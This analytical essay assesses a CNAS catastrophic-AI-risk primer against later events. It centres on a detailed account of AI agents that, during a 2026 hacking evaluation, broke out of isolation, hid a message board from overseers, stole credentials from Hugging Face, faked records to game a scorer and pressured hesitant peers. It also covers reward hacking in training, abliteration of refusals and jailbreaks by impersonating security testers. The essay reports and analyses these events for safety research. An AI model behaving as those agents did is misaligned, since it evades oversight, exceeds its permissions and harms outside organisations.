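Deskilling is a loss of ability over months or years, whereas eroded sensitivity to operations is a loss of awareness that can happen within a shift. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had adopted AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterward. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain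 part of the drop.

### Two accidents with older automation

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew fired in self-defense. British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. The system's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft made about 4,000 flights for every missile that Iraq fired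 at the batteries' area.

The Patriot failure began in the model, the operator and the surrounding system at once, as CNAS would expect. It is good evidence that a human with the power to veto a machine may not use that power, but it is weaker evidence about current AI because the Patriot ran on conventional software.

Tight coupling and emergent behavior can cause an accident even if every operator is alert. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for anyone to intervene. The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 is an example. According to the two US market regulators, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and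 traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net. A five-second automatic halt on the futures exchange then broke the cycle, and prices began to recover.

Misuse also played some part. The British trader Navinder Sarao later admitted to placing fake orders, which US prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. The halt worked partly because none of the trading programs tried to bypass it, which an AI agent might do.

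### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was a group of its own agents. They had been taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not allow a break-in.

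According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the conduct began in May, when agents in training that had no permitted way to contact one another started leaving notes in an internal store of software packages. One agent asked whether any other had found a missing file. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4. Engineers' repairs erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing on July 7.

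The next day an agent that had found its task impossible opened a new message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted there. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

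The agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a check they expected the scorer to make, rather than for the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the copied answers and passed. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the attack an offshoot of this effort to cheat.

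The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that exposed the activity until July 19, when agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

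Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because the email would have been deceptive. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them, chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. This OpenAI model accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

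Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and cites an incident report on cyber testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

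### The case against the 22 issues

The table rates the Hugging Face case on each of CNAS's issues. The ratings are judgments, since CNAS gives no rules for coding an incident.

| Issue | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Agents found unknown software flaws and broke into production servers | Fits |
| Emergent capabilities | Agents trained to work together through an official tool did so without it | Partly: the habit came from training, not only from scale |
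| Latent capabilities | The group achieved things that single agents probably could not | Fits |
| Alignment, specification gaming | Agents sought a passing score by routes that their instructions ruled out | Fits |
| Loss of control | OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing, then stopped them | Partly: it was temporary |
| Robustness | Agents met a situation outside their usual training | Strained: they stayed competent |
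| Calibration | Agents acted on a wrong guess about the scorer | Partly |
| Adversarial attacks | Agents' messages overrode other agents' objections | Strained: no outsider was involved |
| Explainability and interpretability | Agents wrote out their plans, but no monitor was reading them | Partly |
| Automation bias | No person was acting on the agents' advice | No evidence |
| Operator trust | OpenAI relied on its isolated computers | Strained: the trust was in the barrier, not the model |
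| Lumberjack effect | Nobody had handed a manual task to the agents | No evidence |
| Eroded sensitivity to operations | Staff saw warnings from late May, and leaders missed their meaning | Fits |
| Deskilling, enfeeblement | Nothing suggests that staff had lost skills | No evidence |
| Tight coupling | A shared store carried one agent's discovery to hundreds within hours | Fits |
| Emergent behavior | Separate agents divided labor and appointed coordinators | Fits |
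| Release and proliferation | OpenAI had no plan to release the main model | Does not fit |
| Competitive pressures | The published accounts do not examine them | Unknown |
| Deficient safety cultures | Staff let the June test continue, and the rules for raising concerns were unclear | Partly |
| Underinvestment in safety R&D | OpenAI had built suitable monitors but did not run them on this test | Partly |
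| Social resilience | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down | Fits, as a protection |
| Engineering memory life cycles | A day after testing resumed, agents had rebuilt the message board | Strained: the forgetting is meant to take a generation |

Most of the table's issues apply to some degree, which supports the claim that problems do harm in combination. It also shows how easily one incident can fit many issues in a list of 22. The message board alone fits under alignment, latent capabilities, tight coupling and emergent behavior, and an investigator cannot tell from the taxonomy which of these to fix.

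Considering emergent behavior reveals the most that examining a single agent would have missed. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. Recruiters on the board also persuaded agents to end their own runs early, or to risk breaking them, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Testing one agent at a time would have shown the first agent's scruples but not how easily a peer could overcome them. These agents argued, gave orders and took on one another's goals, whereas the trading programs in the Flash Crash reacted only to one another's prices.

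Problems with human supervisors explain little of the cause, because there was no supervisor at the point of action, but they matter much more to the remedy. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training with tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The remedy therefore depends again on whether operators trust the alerts. Suppose that OpenAI runs 100,000 agents a day, that ten of them do something dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 0.5% of the harmless runs. Staff would receive about 500 false alarms for every nine or ten real ones. Under pressure to keep tests running, they might start to dismiss alerts, just as the staff on call in June did not treat a correct alert as a reason to stop.

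OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An automatic halt suits a tightly coupled system, as the futures exchange's five-second pause showed. However, it would give engineers less practice at judging agents' conduct.

### Misalignment, poor containment or both

Some observers attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to weak safeguards at OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* argued that OpenAI could have run all the agents' tools on a system with no outside connection, at small to moderate cost, and that its failure to do so pointed to a broken culture. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that the company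 missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

OpenAI's own experiments lend this reading some support. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold in some cases. That is a large effect, but making the average agent less likely to attack helps less when agents share what they find. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack without those safeguards, a hundredfold cut would still leave ten. In July a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way into its servers, and hundreds of others copied it.

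Others take the case as proof of misalignment. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a textbook example of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that if the case did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he did not know what would.

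The best evidence for this view predates the test. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents had probed out-of-bounds systems more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. It took administrator rights over its computer and changed the time. Training thus taught the behavior that later caused the damage, partly through tasks that the agents could not complete by permitted means.

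The case meets the definition of misalignment in CNAS's *Off Target*, since the instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness and the agents knew it. It is less clear whether they had a lasting objective of their own. Their main aim was a high score on one test, but an agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice its run for strangers, as several did. Some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and sought access and credentials for the group. OpenAI attributes this to agents adopting goals from one another, and suspects that training in official teamwork had generalized to unofficial teamwork. This goes beyond ordinary specification gaming, although nothing suggests that the shared aim would have lasted beyond the test.

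Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gives her personal view that the incident, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and thinks they could then corrupt the company's monitoring and its later models. Her comparison is useful for judging scale and cooperation, but less useful for judging how close a takeover is, because nobody knows how far there is left to go or whether the remaining steps resemble the earlier ones.

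The agents' efforts at concealment can be used as evidence for either side. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have used the same methods on human investigators. One reader of her essay asked whether "rogue agency" was the right description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task.

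CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security, which is the most defensible reading. Perfect isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated, coordinated and tampered with their records inside the test. Agents that respected their instructions would have done no harm even on badly secured computers. Either remedy would have protected Hugging Face in July, but neither is reliable alone. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. Alignment training would have to hold across tens of thousands of agents, even when the few for which it fails send persuasive messages to the others.

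How much of the fault lies in training is disputable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such conduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR's own agreement with OpenAI excluded those questions, so the claim that training reinforced the behavior rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own records. OpenAI has reason to be candid after a public breach, but it also has reason to describe the event as an "outlier scenario", as it does.

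### Harm before deployment

CNAS wrote in 2024 that the integration of AI into high-risk domains was "largely still in its nascent forms", and took this as reassurance that government and industry had time to reduce the danger. This assumes that an AI system can do great harm only after someone has connected it to something important. Nobody had connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, but they got there from a test, through a software store that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

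Dangerous capabilities, alignment and tight coupling all played a part in this case, and all are in the primer's table. Its question about complex systems, however, covers what happens when people add AI to high-risk systems. The primer also needs a question about systems that an agent can reach without anyone having added it to them, though little in 2024 suggested that chatbots would soon be able to get into a company's servers on their own. Its high-risk domains should also include developers' test environments, which combine the most capable models with weakened safeguards and, in this case, a shared service that connected thousands of them.

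The systems an AI is integrated into still determine how much harm a failure does. The damage at Hugging Face was limited and the company contained it without government help, so on CNAS's scale this was an emergency at most. The same agents could have done far more harm inside a hospital network or a payment system, and the number of such systems that depend on AI, or that an agent could operate once inside, grows with adoption. The primer's order of emphasis is therefore more useful for judging how large a catastrophe could be than for predicting where one will begin.

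The primer also recommended better testing of models' capabilities, but OpenAI was doing that kind of testing when the July breach occurred. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator has to give it hard tasks, ample time and few restraints, and the agents went furthest out of bounds under those conditions. The US government's voluntary pre-release testing would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

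## Whether AI has made deliberate mass harm easier

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Companies and governments have spent more effort on cases where a person wants to do great harm and an AI system makes it easier. The primer covers that danger mainly under new capabilities, which it divides into dangerous, emergent and latent capabilities.

When developers test for dangerous capabilities, they look mainly for hacking skill and the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. Most of these skills also have legitimate uses. Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that a model able to assist with legitimate virology experiments can probably assist with harmful ones, so a developer cannot minimize the risk without making the model less useful. A developer can also fail to notice a dangerous skill before selling the model because the skill is "emergent"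 or "latent".

### Sudden jumps and how testers score them

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost everything wrong on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose abruptly at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous skills emerge this way, a company could test one model, find no sign of a skill, and then find it fully developed in the next model.

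Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the tests. A test that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer hides progress on the parts. For example, a ten-step task might be given to five imaginary models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before.

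| Computing power | Chance of getting any one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy at each step rises by ten points from each model to the next. On a 100-question test with no partial credit, though, the two smallest models would probably get at most one answer right, and the largest would get about 35. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic and found steady improvement where Wei and Tay's group had found a jump. They also reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of test tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

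This affects the size of the danger less than it first seems, because harm is often all or nothing too. A weapon that needs ten successful steps does not work after nine. But testers have a better chance of seeing a jump coming if they count the steps a model completes as well as the tasks it finishes.

### Abilities that testers have not yet brought out

Better prompting can reveal a latent capability. In 2022 Google researchers gave PaLM, their largest language model at the time, a set of school math problems, and it solved about 18% of them. When they showed it a few examples with the working written out, it solved 57%, although they had not changed its parameters.

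Letting a model use more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) can have a similar effect. In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had AI agents attack a simulated company network. Raising their limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens got them up to 59% further and required no extra skill from the person running them. Tools and more training can improve performance further.

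Testers stop after some weeks, while users may go on trying new prompts and tools for years, so a test establishes only the least that a model can do. The problem is worse if users can retrain the model themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after someone has deliberately trained it for harm.

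### Biology

CNAS acknowledged that AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any one domain. Two months later, it applied its four safety dimensions to biology in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) and called AI's effect so far "marginal".

CNAS distinguished states from terrorists. States have had the means to make biological weapons but little reason to use them on a large scale, since a disease may spread to the attacker's own population. Terrorists and lone attackers have tried, but mostly failed because the work is difficult. AI might someday give states more reason to use such weapons by making them more precise, and it might make terrorists more capable. CNAS considered the risk from terrorists more pressing, and worried most about models that could help a novice work out why an experiment had gone wrong. It reported that experts disagreed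 about how close terrorists already were without AI. Some thought that storing and spreading a pathogen was far harder than most people realize, while others pointed to experiments in which scientists had built powerful viruses from commercial supplies with apparent ease.

AI companies had made bolder forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack.

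The best public test of the claim about novices is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

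Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), although a gap of that size could still be chance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

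The models were least useful for work that required exact technical choices, and they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Because only nine people finished, the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The steady lead at intermediate steps is what one would expect if the models helped a little with each step, as in the upper rows of the table above, but did not yet make much difference to the whole task. Models have also become much more capable since the summer of 2025. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no training, whereas a terrorist group might have a trained biologist and no laboratory. The trial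 is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn beginners into weapon makers, but it provides almost no evidence about experts.

Developers' decisions in 2026 suggest that skilled users are the greater worry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In June, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

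It is hard to tell from these decisions how dangerous the models are. When a company adds protections because it cannot prove a model harmless, better tests might later show that the model is either harmless or dangerous. CNAS's word "marginal" still fits the published evidence on beginners, but the developers who have seen the most data no longer claim that it fits trained, well-funded teams.

### Hacking

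The 2024 statement is most out of date on cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at a few points. Some security specialists doubted that figure because the company published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. If the figure is roughly right, AI reduced the skilled labor the attacks needed more than it introduced a new kind of attack.

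The AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can get in attacking a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to overrun completely. At a fixed budget, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 in February 2026. Two months later the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. No tested model had done so before that spring, but the average number of steps completed had been rising for a year and a half. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the same models might do worse against a company with a well-staffed security team.

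In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The 2025 version of the policy reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the designation leads to restrictions on who can use the model's full abilities, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

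If AI gets better at hacking, the danger increases only if attackers benefit more than defenders. Caleb Withers argues in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that they may. Defenders must protect everything because an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI had so far reduced that disadvantage by letting defenders check far more activity and respond immediately. Withers expects the newest models to favor attackers, partly because the strongest performance is becoming more expensive. Suppose a thorough AI search for weaknesses costs $50,000. A gang can pay that for one hospital, but a health service with 200 hospitals would need $10 million to search them all as carefully.

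But if the 200 hospitals run the same software, one search and one repair could protect them all. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 separate effects of AI on hacking and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* is more favorable to defenders. It argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective, because AI is good at detecting things, poor at deception and creativity, and apt to use clumsy methods that are easy to spot. In the July break-in, the agents found flaws that nobody had known about, which is evidence against part of this argument, but Hugging Face noticed the intruders and shut them out, which supports the rest.

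The primer's sentence was about risk, and no cyberattack using AI has yet caused a catastrophe as the primer defines it. But as a description of late 2026, the sentence would badly mislead readers about hacking. It is unclear how long attackers will keep an advantage while defenders repair old software, which hospitals, water companies and local governments are usually slow to do.

### What terrorists have done with chatbots

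Evidence from real groups is rare. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. They told Juelich that the group had used the leading commercial models since 2023 to handle weapons, develop tactics and avoid detection. She also mentions that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Claude Code in place of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. She says none of this has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

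Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts cannot show how many attacks would have failed without AI. The interviews do establish that a poor rural insurgency found the technology worth adopting early. That fits poorly with Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which found limited evidence of any significant gain in terrorists' operational ability and described many predicted threats as speculation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings are compatible with that forecast, but she disagrees about whether small gains stay small, since several former members credited AI with helping them learn to turn drones into weapons, a new ability for the group.

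Most developers' safety tests check whether a model can help cause a pandemic or attack the power grid, so they don't cover AI that makes a group somewhat better at ordinary violence. Such a group may kill hundreds of people over several years without any single event that officials would call a catastrophe.

### After a model's release

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious users, close their accounts and change the model if someone finds a new way to misuse it. Once it publishes the parameters, it can no longer do any of this or recall the copies. Release and proliferation are therefore central to misuse.

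Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes little effort. A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, which leaves a recognizable pattern in its parameters. People can find and cancel that pattern, a procedure known as abliteration. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests of the kind an attacker might make and scored how consistently they refused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100, while an abliterated copy scored about 3.

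Three in five models failed the test, including every abliterated model. Untampered models with open and closed parameters scored about the same, so the danger of openness lies in users' ability to tamper with the models. The pass mark was strict, since one complete answer about mass casualties was enough to fail. The test measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer would work, and a small model that refuses nothing may still know little. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the nonprofit found no evidence that terrorists were using the models it tested.

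How capable an uncensored model is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts the gap at "only several months", based on a 2025 estimate. Casper estimates about six months and therefore expects an open-weight model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* suggests that open models already equal or surpass closed ones in some domains. These are mostly estimates of general ability, but the gap in a specialty such as hacking or virology could be wider or narrower. If six months is about right, a company that restricts a dangerous model gives everyone else about half a year to prepare, which helps only if they use that time.

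The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, traces how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a first major attack by biological, chemical or cyber means. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Its central claim, as Casper summarized it for the Harvard Gazette, is that the attack will probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. An attacker would have to trick a closed model into helping, but could use an open-weight model as it comes, retrain it for a few thousand dollars at most, or download a version that someone else has already uncensored. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised uncensored models.

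Casper argues that a developer who combines every known protection can make a closed model very secure against persistent misuse, which leaves the other two sources. But the claim covers nearly every model, and after an attack almost anyone could describe the safeguards that failed as poor. The prediction would be more precise if it named in advance the protections that count as adequate. There is also some evidence against Casper's confidence in closed models. Juelich writes that on November 18 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The companies may have concentrated their strongest filters on biology and hacking, leaving weaker ones for requests about bombs. Juelich co-wrote the Belfer paper, so her article and the paper do not independently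 support each other.

Open models also help defenders, as the Hugging Face case showed. To analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, the company's staff first tried leading commercial models. These refused because their safeguards treated the real attack code in the records as a request for help with hacking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, which they could run on their own machines, keeping the evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face afterward recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial services and having a vetted model in reserve for work that those services reject.

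### Refusing a criminal and obeying an operator

The refusals that hindered Hugging Face were safeguards against misuse, and they worked as designed. They did nothing to make a model keep to its operator's aims, which is a separate goal that can even conflict with preventing misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* treats the spread of dangerous tools to malicious people and deceptive behavior by the models as two dimensions of one crisis. Progress on either may leave the other unchanged.

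A model that served its operator perfectly would be very useful to a criminal operator. An abliterated model comes close to this because its tendency to refuse requests has been largely removed. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 report got Claude to do much of what they wanted by pretending to be security specialists testing a client's defenses. But Claude hampered them by overstating its findings and inventing passwords that did not work. Correcting such errors makes a model more useful to both honest customers and spies, so better alignment with the user increases the need for safeguards against misuse.

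A safety report that gives only refusal rates does not show what a model will do to finish a permitted task, which a hospital or an army needs to know before it gives an agent its passwords.

Both dangers can also occur in one event. An extortionist might set an agent to lock one company's files, and the agent might spread to the company's suppliers because they offered an easier way in. The crime would begin as misuse but grow because the agent went beyond what the criminal intended. OpenAI could stop its agents in July by shutting down its own computers. A criminal running an open-weight model on rented machines might not be able to stop his, and he would have good reason not to call for help.

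## Whether competition and secrecy make China the likeliest origin

The primer's most contentious conclusion is the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China," which CNAS calls perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risks it studied. The argument depends mainly on the fourth safety dimension, the conditions in which people develop AI. Secrecy is part of the argument. A criminal who loses control of an AI agent has good reason to keep quiet about it, and companies and governments sometimes do too.

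### How the five conditions do harm

Competition makes delay expensive. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $200 million in lost sales and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion. On average, the test saves the company only $50 million and society as a whole $1 billion, so the company skips it. Rivalry makes the month costly, since a monopolist's customers would still be there when the test ended. Governments face a similar choice, with military advantage in place of sales.

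In a deficient safety culture, warnings do not change decisions. The night before the space shuttle Challenger lifted off in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against the launch because cold might stiffen the seals in the booster rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. OpenAI's staff made a smaller mistake of this kind in June 2026, when they let a test continue after a correct alert.

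Companies underinvest in safety research because they keep most of the profit from a more capable model, while competitors can use their published safety research for free. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of the AI research papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. That figure is old, counts papers rather than money, and leaves out research that companies don't publish. Companies' promises are not a reliable guide to their investment either. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, and it dissolved the team ten months later.

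Social resilience reduces the harm a failure causes. If an attack shut down card payments for a week, a country where shops still took cash would suffer much less than one where they did not.

Engineers can also forget why an old precaution existed. In 1977 the British engineers Sibly and Walker noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and two steel bridges in 1970. Designers are cautious with a new type of bridge. When it succeeds, the next generation builds longer and lighter versions, until one meets a force that the early bridges were sturdy enough to withstand. Five dates are too few to establish a cycle, but the explanation doesn't depend on one. AI companies replace their models within months, so the same forgetting could happen much faster.

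### The argument about China

CNAS singles out China because of the Communist Party's drive to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both of CNAS, had developed this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), which begins with Chernobyl. The arms race got most of the attention during the Cold War, but the worst nuclear accident happened at an obscure Soviet power station, through a flawed design, operators' errors and a bungled government response. Drexel and Kelley expect something similar with AI.

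China wants to be the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley argue that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader. They cite Mao's Great Leap Forward, a forced industrialization that led to a famine that killed about 30 million people, and the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket crashed into a Chinese town. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

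Their evidence on crises concerns officials who hide bad news to protect their careers. In the 1990s local officials suppressed reports that contaminated blood was spreading HIV, and at least a million people caught it. The government concealed the SARS epidemic of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a health system designed to prevent another cover-up. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan, the government again took weeks to admit that it was spreading between people. It did so on January 20, 2020, after seven million people had left the city.

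Censorship prevents the public from learning from disasters. Drexel and Kelley say that American disasters tend to lead to publicity and then stricter rules, while China has a "culture of disaster amnesia". Scandals over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and poisoned infant formula in 2008 brought loud promises of reform but, in their view, little improvement in safety. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that optimism about AI is not dangerous by itself, but she worries about its sources, including a government that hides accidents and harasses the people who report them.

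The three reasons strengthen one another. Haste causes more accidents, frightened officials delay the response, and censorship keeps later engineers from learning what went wrong. On CNAS's scale, bad handling alone can turn a smaller accident into a catastrophe.

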